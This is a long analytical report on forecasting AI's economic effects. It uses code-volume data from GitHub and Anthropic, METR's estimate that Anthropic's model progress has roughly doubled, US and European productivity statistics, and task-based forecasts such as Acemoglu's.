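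The main advantage of volume data for forecasters is speed. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of pull requests merged on public GitHub grew along a steady trend from 2019 to 2024 and then rose well above it in early 2025, as Claude Code and similar agents spread. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits jumped again when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. National productivity statistics are too broad to show a change in one profession that quickly. If a new kind of tool starts to change how accountants or lawyers work, the number of documents they produce will probably be among the first data to show it.

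Volume data can also set an upper limit on estimates of productivity gains. If people in an occupation use AI for only 2% of their working hours, a forecaster should doubt any claim that it has doubled their output, because those few hours would have to be enormously more productive.

The size of the gain is much harder to infer from a rise in volume. The percentage rise in software releases was about 4% as large as the rise in lines of code for autocomplete, and about 3% as large for agents. For books, readers gained 7% from a 200% rise in releases, which is also a ratio of about 3%. These ratios come from only two industries and compare different kinds of benefit, so they may not apply elsewhere. But a forecaster who knows only that a raw count has tripled would do better to start from a gain of 5% to 10% than from 200%, and then look for evidence about customers.

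## Code volume and research progress at AI companies

Few companies that report a surge in code can show what it achieved, but AI companies partly can, because they and outside researchers test each new model on many of the same problems as the previous one. At Anthropic, code per person has risen about eightfold, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A forecaster has to explain why the speedup is so much smaller than the increase in code, and judge whether METR's estimate is reliable.

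### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes the comparison slightly differently, as code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, before it reached eight.

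Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Fortune (2026). If the share were exactly 80%, staff would be writing the other 20% themselves, or 1.6 times as much code as they used to write in total. Hardly anyone at an AI company still writes that much code by hand, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. An uplift of 3x means that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its researchers did everything, including meetings and thinking, three times as fast without it. The simplest version of the model is:

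U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is the multiple by which code output has grown, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. The formula treats research as a product of code and other work, and assumes that AI speeds up only the code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and M is 8, then β is 0.5 and U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. METR applied the same square-root rule to the engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

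Kwa set the share of time researchers used to spend coding at one half because that was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. With an eightfold rise in code, uplift is 2x if the share was one third and 4x if it was two thirds.

The square-root rule also assumes that code can replace other research work to a moderate degree. Kwa tested this with a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. The square-root rule corresponds to a σ of 1.

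| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding after AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the eightfold rise in code is already fixed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding once AI makes it faster. AI must then speed up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code, and the freed hours let them do about two-thirds more of everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise, but they do far less other work.

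The estimate is this stable only for code growth multiples near 7.4, where the effects of a small change in σ cancel out. If Anthropic's code had grown twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4x with a σ of 0.5 and 6.0x with a σ of 2.

Kwa's model also implies that research doesn't need code and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, and researchers had split their time equally between the two, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. But this argument depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time, which the sceptics doubt.

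### Wordy code, useless code and fun

To estimate how much wordier AI code is, Kwa compared the work of 10 programmers in METR's 2025 trial on tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they couldn't. Their finished work had about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 to adjust for wordiness leaves a 4.4-fold increase.

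AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code where a mistake would ruin an expensive experiment. Kwa's adjustment for this alone lowers the uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it and newer models didn't seem much wordier. However, Kwa acknowledges that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it grow.

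Some of the new code may also do very little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a full redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa argues that such Cadillac tasks can't be worthless, because a sensible person would do other work if it were a better use of the time. But this sets a very low minimum on their value. If AI does such a task 25 times faster, each hour it would have taken by hand need only be worth 4% of an hour of ordinary work.

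The lower bound no longer holds if people use AI because they enjoy it. A team might go from spending half its time coding to spending 80%, because coding with AI is more fun than meetings. If AI makes coding five times faster, the team produces eight times as much code, the same increase as at Anthropic, but does 60% less of everything else. Under the square-root rule, its uplift is 1.8x, compared with 2.2x if it had kept its old schedule. Kwa's formula would put the team's uplift at 2.83x.

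Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, raised several of these problems in a comment that Kwa published with the estimate. Rush finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of about 1.6x under the square-root rule. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that the figure covers the right people. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped, even if nobody else wrote more.

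Kwa still puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5x, partly because AI helps with more than code. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of 4x in a March 2026 survey. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. Greenblatt's test is whether Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour.

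Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's Codex, which are based on how many hours the work would take by hand instead of lines of code, also suggest a smaller gain. On 92% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, the 41 core contributors each produced less than 24 hours' worth of work, or three eight-hour days, and even these figures are an upper bound on time saved. OpenAI's engineers may use AI differently from Anthropic's, but the comparison is another reason not to treat eight times the code as eight times the work.

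### METR's assessment of model progress

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

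METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate their later acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

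The shape of the curve matters as well as its average slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump plus a lasting acceleration of 1.6x to 1.7x also fits well. If that fit is right, a forecaster who extends 1.9x into the future would be counting a one-off gain as if it happened every year.

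METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Other factors could explain the remaining 20%, and perhaps more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A better training method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped researchers find it. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes also named hiring as one of the biggest factors.

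Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens. The conclusion may still be right, but forecasters should treat it as the opinion of well-informed outsiders because others can't reproduce it.

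In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators.

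The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a doubling is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

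### Why research speeds up less than researchers

Researchers who write code three times as fast still have to wait for experiments to run. The amount of computing power limits how many ideas they can test, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula, which Kwa quotes:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power grows no faster than it would have without AI, the second term is 1. Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.83x would then speed up research by only 1.77x, and doubling research speed would require an uplift of 3.5x. This explains how Kwa could estimate an uplift above 2x while Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

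Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Ajeya Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires better methods to arrive three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding those methods, so tripling the pace takes a ninefold uplift in labour.

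The table applies this reasoning to several of METR's estimates, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each case.

| Progress compared with the earlier pace | Part of that due to AI | Required speed-up in finding better methods | Required researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 4.0x | 16x |

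The all-developer estimate of 1.4x implies an uplift of 2.7x, close to what Kwa inferred from the code. The main estimate of 1.9x implies about 6x. Both could be right if AI now helps with much more than coding, or if uplift has grown quickly since the spring. Alternatively, the index may overstate the acceleration, or more of the acceleration may have come from something other than AI.

Cotra's own figure is higher still, perhaps 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea then takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. Cotra considers the match surprisingly good, but the staff figure is another self-report, and both numbers are very uncertain.

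The assumption about computing power has less support than the arithmetic suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress, computing power can't be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believed. In that case, the required uplift would be smaller than in the table. Davidson adds that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and that some of the recent progress may have been easier to make.

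### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind uses AI for coding on a similar scale but reported a different result. In October 2026 the company said it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment.

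This is strong evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its main work. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's acceleration isn't real, because the two companies use different indexes and Google DeepMind measured itself. Google's staff may also have been giving AI smaller tasks. An engineer who has to steer nearly nine changes in ten can't get eight times as much done, even if AI writes most of the code.

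A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal while progress stays on trend if other sources of progress are slowing down, and the newest models may have changed the situation since October. But an executive promoting a product has reasons to credit AI, and a remark in an interview shouldn't outweigh an index that the company tracked over time.

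### Eight times the code and twice the progress

The figures of eight and two don't cover quite the same period. The eight is for the second quarter of 2026, while METR's estimate is an average over a year that began when code per person was only about 2.5 times its old level. If code takes time to affect progress, the models METR examined did not yet show the full effect of the spring's code. The true gap is therefore probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

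Even so, similar increases in code volume can accompany very different results. The GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied also produced about eight times as many lines once they used agents, but they released only 20% more software. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported no acceleration, even though AI was writing most of its code. News that an AI company's code output has grown sixteenfold should therefore barely change a forecast of AI progress. Progress at Anthropic has grown roughly with the cube root of code volume, though one company over one year is not enough to establish that relationship. If it held, going from eight to sixteen times the original code volume would raise the pace of progress from 2x to 2.5x.

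Forecasters should start from direct measures of model progress and use code volume mainly to check whether a claimed speed-up is possible. The forecast then depends more on which of METR's estimates they choose than on the code data. If the new pace lasts, a benchmark result expected in two years at the old pace should arrive in about 13 months at 1.9x, 17 months at 1.4x and 22 months at 1.1x. For a company whose acceleration nobody outside has examined, 1.4x is a more cautious starting point than 1.9x, and Google DeepMind's report is a reason to give real weight to the possibility of no acceleration.

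## US productivity statistics in 2025 and 2026

There is no benchmark for a whole economy like those for AI models, so forecasters rely on official statistics of output per hour, which cover most businesses but don't separate the effect of AI from anything else. The latest US figures are easy to misread. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests a boom, but it grew 2.1% over the year to that quarter, which suggests an ordinary good year.

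### Why 3.6% and 2.1% are both right

Output per hour rose by about 0.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is an annualised rate of 3.6%, the growth that would result from four quarters of the same gain. The yearly rate compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, so it is close to the average of the last four annualised rates, which were 1.8%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%.

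Yearly productivity growth can slow while quarterly growth speeds up. *Q1 2026*, a review for the Productivity Institute, a British research body, reported growth of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter (Fleming, 2026). That year included two quarters of 2025 with annualised growth of 4.1% and 5.2%. The yearly rate has since fallen to 2.1% because those two quarters are no longer in the comparison.

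A single quarter is also unreliable because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its figures as better data arrive. These are annualised rates:

| Quarter | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The average revision in the table is 0.9 points, which is more than most forecasters expect AI to add in a year. The 3.6% estimate of quarterly productivity growth will probably change too. On 25 November, statisticians raised their estimate of third-quarter GDP growth by 0.9 points to 4.3% (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). If growth in nonfarm business output is revised up by the same amount and the estimate of hours doesn't change, quarterly productivity growth becomes about 4.5% and yearly growth about 2.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to publish its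 productivity revision on 8 December.

### Brynjolfsson, Slok and Furman

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that a US productivity take-off had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. From these figures, he estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. He thought American firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to be sure. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

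The official figures ended up lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. In its first report on the fourth quarter, the BLS said productivity grew 2.8% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. That seemed to confirm the estimate, but the BLS then lowered the figure to 2.5%. Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1% higher than in 2024, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports. That growth is 0.7 points above the decade's 1.4% average, about half the margin Brynjolfsson described.

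Apollo economist Torsten Slok wrote in the same week that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He also saw no sign of it in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He allowed that a J-curve might explain the delay, but added "Maybe not". Jason Furman, by contrast, became less sceptical in March. San Francisco Fed president Daly (2026) called the effect uncertain in *The AI Moment*.

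In February, the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts government revenue, included a productivity gain from AI in its projections for the first time, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Government budget projections therefore already depend partly on whether AI is raising productivity.

TFP fits Brynjolfsson's account worst of all the official data. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP growth in private nonfarm business fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, the second year in a row that growth slowed. Under the J-curve, measured TFP growth should speed up during a harvest phase instead of slowing.

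Firms may still be spending heavily on reorganising around AI, which would hold measured TFP down. That would be consistent with the productivity J-curve, but it would mean that the gains from this spending had not begun to appear in measured productivity in 2025. Annual TFP figures also stop at the end of 2025, before AI agents were in wide use, so they would miss any gains from that wider use.

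The same BLS figures allow a rough split of the 2.1% growth in output per hour. Capital grew by 2.7%, hours by about 0.5%, and labour input, which also counts workers' experience and education, by 1.1%. With the weights these numbers imply, more capital per hour added about 0.8 points, a more experienced or better-educated workforce added 0.4, and TFP added the remaining 0.8 or so. AI could have contributed to any of the three, but so could the other factors economists have proposed.

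### Weak hiring and revised payrolls

Employers hired very few people in 2025 and 2026. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) that the labour force is growing slowly and that growth in total hours has slowed with it. In the third quarter of 2026, hours rose by 0.1% and output by 3.7%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

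Gaps like this are common. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, finds that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950. It estimates that productivity grew 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average of about 2% and much closer to the official figure than Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is.

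The payroll revision removed 403,000 jobs from a total of about 160 million, or 0.25%. With output unchanged, this raised measured productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point, a smaller effect than the headlines suggested. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, without changing its estimates of output.

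Some of those hours may actually have been worked. Fleming explains that many employers count unauthorised immigrants when they report headcount to the BLS, but leave them out of state unemployment-insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The BLS uses those records to correct its payroll figures once a year. If 500,000 people who are still working have disappeared from the records, official productivity is about 0.3% too high. That would explain a few tenths of a point of productivity growth in one year, but it would keep raising growth only if the number of missing workers kept rising.

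Weak hiring of juniors also raises the average experience of the workforce, which probably accounts for some of the 0.4 points from experience and education. But Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, says in the Marketplace article that productivity might be growing even faster if more people were changing jobs, because they often move to jobs that suit their skills better.

### Data centres and the equipment inside them

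Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The Decoder suggests that Brynjolfsson's most obvious oversight was treating such growth as a gain from using AI.

Building a data centre can raise GDP without raising output per hour. Suppose a company building one spends $60 million on imported chips and $40 million on American construction and engineering. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the American workers on the project add as much value per hour as the average worker, output and hours rise in proportion and national productivity stays the same. The spending raises productivity immediately only if those workers are more productive than average, or if their employers were already paying them for hours in which they had little work.

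The effect is larger once the building is running, because a data centre sells a lot of computing with very few staff. That gain appears in the statistics as capital per hour. The 2025 figures fit this explanation well, since output per hour grew faster than its recent average while TFP growth slowed. They don't prove it, because the capital figure covers lorries and office buildings as well as chips. If the explanation is right, the higher growth is real but will last only as long as companies keep adding equipment at this pace.

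### Staff who work harder

Firms that don't hire may get more out of their existing staff. A study of 200 employees at an American technology company, described in Fortune (2026), found that staff who used AI saved time on their tasks, filled it with other work and took fewer breaks. Most ended up working longer.

Skipping breaks and working unpaid evenings can both raise measured productivity. Recorded hours include breaks, so someone who works through one produces more in the same recorded time. The BLS takes hours mainly from employers' payroll reports, so it can miss some of the unpaid evening work that salaried staff do.

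Unrecorded work could explain the 0.7 points by which 2025 beat the decade's average only if every full-time worker put in about 17 more unrecorded minutes a week, and then added another 17 each year to keep growth that high. That is plausible for one year but not for five. Nobody has measured unrecorded work for the whole country, and one technology company is a poor guide to hospitals and warehouses. AI may also be leading staff to take on more work, in which case part of the gain comes from the tools and part from effort that people may not be able to sustain.

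### The information sector

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports what looks like the clearest sign of AI in the official data. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per worker grew by 13.7% in the information sector (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing), compared with 2.17% in the whole economy.

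The information sector was growing fast long before generative AI. Its output per worker rose by an average of 7.68% a year between 2010 and 2026, compared with 1.22% for the whole economy. Both recently grew at 1.8 times their usual rates, so the sector grew about six times as fast as the economy in both periods. A forecaster who sees only the recent comparison would credit AI with a gap that has existed for well over a decade.

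Growth in the information sector still sped up by about six percentage points, a large increase. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, noticed in early 2026 that output in information and communication technology was rising while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. But this industry also makes and sells AI. When a cloud company rents out more computing power, the sector's output rises whether or not the company's customers gain anything.

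Equipment may also explain much of the growth. BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* shows that the sector's output rose 4.1% that year while capital rose 6.5% and labour input fell 0.9%, so TFP grew only 0.8%.

The sector employs 1.8% of American workers, but each produces $585,000 a year in 2017 prices, about four times the national average of $143,000. It therefore makes about 7% of the country's output. Growth of 13.7% in the sector adds about one percentage point to the national growth rate, and growth at its usual 7.68% would add almost 0.6. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it would be adding around 0.4 points a year to national growth.

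The same numbers rule out a shift of workers into the information sector as the source of the growth. If 0.1% of all workers moved there from jobs with average output, national output per worker would rise by 0.3% without any industry improving. But employment in the sector has been falling, so this effect should recently have lowered national productivity growth.

### How many years it takes to see a gain

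Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab told Quartz that the data are "really, really noisy". Forecasters have to wait longer to identify a real productivity gain when the data are noisier.

Over the past two decades, annual growth in US output per hour has had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, or about 1 point without the pandemic years of 2020 and 2022. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of years. By the usual rule, a gain is clear when it is at least twice as large as the remaining noise, so:

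years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

After that many years, a real gain of the given size has a 50% chance of passing the test. An 80% chance requires using 2.8 instead of 2.

| True gain from AI | Standard deviation | Years for an even chance | Years for a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 1.0 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.5 points a year | 1.4 | 31 | 61 |
| 1.5 points a year | 1.0 | 2 | 3.5 |
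| 1.5 points a year | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 |

If AI began adding 1.5 points a year to productivity growth at the start of 2025, there would be an even chance of seeing the effect clearly in the statistics by mid-2028, using the larger standard deviation. If it is adding 0.5 points, the top of the range that the surveys of workers and executives suggested, reaching an even chance would take decades. One year of 2.7% growth is weak evidence of a faster trend, because growth at least that high would occur by chance in about one year in six even if the true rate were still 1.4%.

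The table is also calculated as if forecasters knew how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If they estimate it from the 12 years of the previous business cycle, the waiting time for a gain of 1.5 points rises from 3.5 years to about 5. A gain of 0.5 points would never pass the test, because the average from that cycle is too uncertain. But the true waiting times are somewhat shorter because some of the noise cancels out, as when output per hour fell at a 1.8% rate in the first quarter of 2025 and then jumped in the second.

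Noise also matters when comparing business cycles. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in 2007–2019. The 0.7-percentage-point difference is only 1 to 1.5 times its margin of noise.

Choosing a better starting date doesn't help. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the start of 2023, so AI can't have caused the first part of that acceleration. Productivity had also just fallen in 2022, and measuring from a low point makes growth look faster. Fleming's estimate of a 2.5% trend, the strongest since the boom of 1997–2005, comes from a statistical filter that is least reliable at the end of a series, and yearly growth has fallen since Fleming published it.

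### What AI should look like across industries

Even a clear national acceleration in productivity would not show that AI caused it. Differences between industries are more informative. If AI is responsible, productivity growth should rise most above its past rate in the industries where workers use AI most. The acceleration should follow adoption. It should appear in TFP as well as in output per hour, because output per hour can also rise when workers get new equipment. And it should reach industries that buy AI, such as law, insurance and accounting, as well as those that sell it.

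A technology that was starting to help the whole economy should raise productivity in more industries, but the 2025 figures don't show this yet. TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the 20 November BLS report. A year earlier, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) had found increases in 13 of 21.

Wholesale trade is also an unlikely place for AI's effects to appear first. Its TFP fell 1.2% in 2024. According to FRED's *Output per Worker for Wholesale Trade*, output per worker changed by 2.2%, −1.8%, −2.4%, 2.9% and 4.2% in the five years from 2021, an average of only 1% a year. The industry's recovery in 2024 and 2025 from two bad years is enough to explain why it came top.

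BLS's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026) lists professional and technical services among the industries with the fastest TFP growth between 2019 and 2024. Optimists can cite this as evidence of AI gains because these services, which include law, consulting and software design, are among the heaviest users of AI. But more than half of that period came before ChatGPT, so comparing their growth before and after 2022 is more useful.

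AI adoption outside the technology sector also looks too shallow to have had a large effect on national productivity in 2025. Fleming cites research on S&P 500 companies which found that half of the technology firms, but fewer than 6% of the others, had deeply integrated AI into their business processes. If the firms using AI seriously produced a fifth of all output, they would have needed to raise their productivity by an extra 3.5% in one year to account for the 0.7 points.

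Comparing industries could also shorten the time needed to detect an effect of AI on productivity. Growth in output per worker in wholesale trade has a standard deviation of almost three points, twice the national figure, and other industries may be similar. If a researcher splits 19 such industries into heavy and light users of AI, a gap of 0.5 points a year between the groups would take about 28 years to detect, hardly less than with national data. With 86 industries, the number of manufacturing industries for which the BLS publishes TFP, it would take about six. Narrow industries are noisier than broad ones, so six is optimistic, but a forecaster will learn more from detailed industry data than from another quarter of national data.

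### Europe's acceleration in 2025

European workers can use the same chatbots as Americans, and their productivity growth also sped up in 2025. The OECD estimates that productivity growth in the European Union rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025. That is still slower than in the United States, but the increase of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the 0.7 points by which US growth exceeded its ten-year average.

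The OECD sees tentative signs that AI is contributing to the strong US productivity figures and to efficiency gains in some service industries. Across its members, total factor productivity grew fastest in 2024 in information and communication services and professional services, where an optimist would first look for AI's effects.

The Dutch figures look more like an ordinary recovery. ActuMa's *Arbeidsproductiviteit stijgt, maar groei komt met minder gewerkte uren* (2026) reports that output per hour in the Netherlands' commercial sector rose 2.5% in 2025 while people worked fewer hours, and that trade and manufacturing contributed most. Trade also led in the United States, and the heaviest users of AI did not lead in either country's statistics for that year. If Europe's acceleration is a rebound from a very weak 2024, it should fade within a year or two, whereas gains from AI should grow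 as more firms adopt it.

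## Turning early evidence into a forecast

National statistics may take years or decades to show what AI adds to productivity, so many forecasters start from tasks instead. They estimate what share of the economy's work AI can help with and how much cheaper it makes that work, then multiply the two. Two well-known forecasts use this method, but one predicts a gain 17 times as large as the other.

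### Hulten's theorem

The method comes from the economist Charles Hulten. By Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in a task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about the task's share of the economy times its cost saving. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The forecaster doesn't need to predict where the freed bookkeepers go, as long as they find work that is about as productive.

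The theorem is reliable only for small changes, because a task's share of the economy shifts as the task gets cheaper. For larger changes, Cunningham and Whitfill describe a common extension that multiplies the share by the natural logarithm of the speed-up. It assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on the task, so if the task takes a fifth as long, they do it five times as often. For a 10% saving, the logarithm is 10.5%, which makes little difference. If AI makes the task five times faster, the saving is 80% but the logarithm is 161%.

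The table shows how much output per hour would rise if AI sped up 11% of all work. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the other 89% of the work limits the gain. If tasks can easily replace one another, people can do more of the tasks AI speeds up in place of other work.

| Speed-up on 11% of work | Fixed proportions | Constant share of time | Easy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (27% less time) | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
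| 5x | 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 20x | 12% | 39% | 209% |

If AI saves about a quarter of the time, as workers report in surveys, assumptions about bottlenecks barely affect the forecast. If it speeds tasks up fivefold, the choice of assumption can more than quadruple the forecast. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good people get at the rest. This is a reason to lean towards assuming that tasks are needed in fixed proportions.

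The theorem also leaves out gains from new tasks, because a task that nobody did before AI had no share of the economy to multiply by the saving. The error is small for a Cadillac task but large for a new medicine. Aghion and colleagues also consider AI that helps people find new ideas, which could raise productivity growth for as long as the ideas keep coming. Neither of the two forecasts includes this effect.

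### Acemoglu's 0.7%

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who also worked on the 2014 study of computers in manufacturing, made the low forecast. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the American gain over ten years in four steps:

1. AI can help with about 20% of work tasks.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
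3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. This is the average of 40% in a 2023 writing experiment and 14% among the customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied.
4. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total factor productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53%, because the early experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

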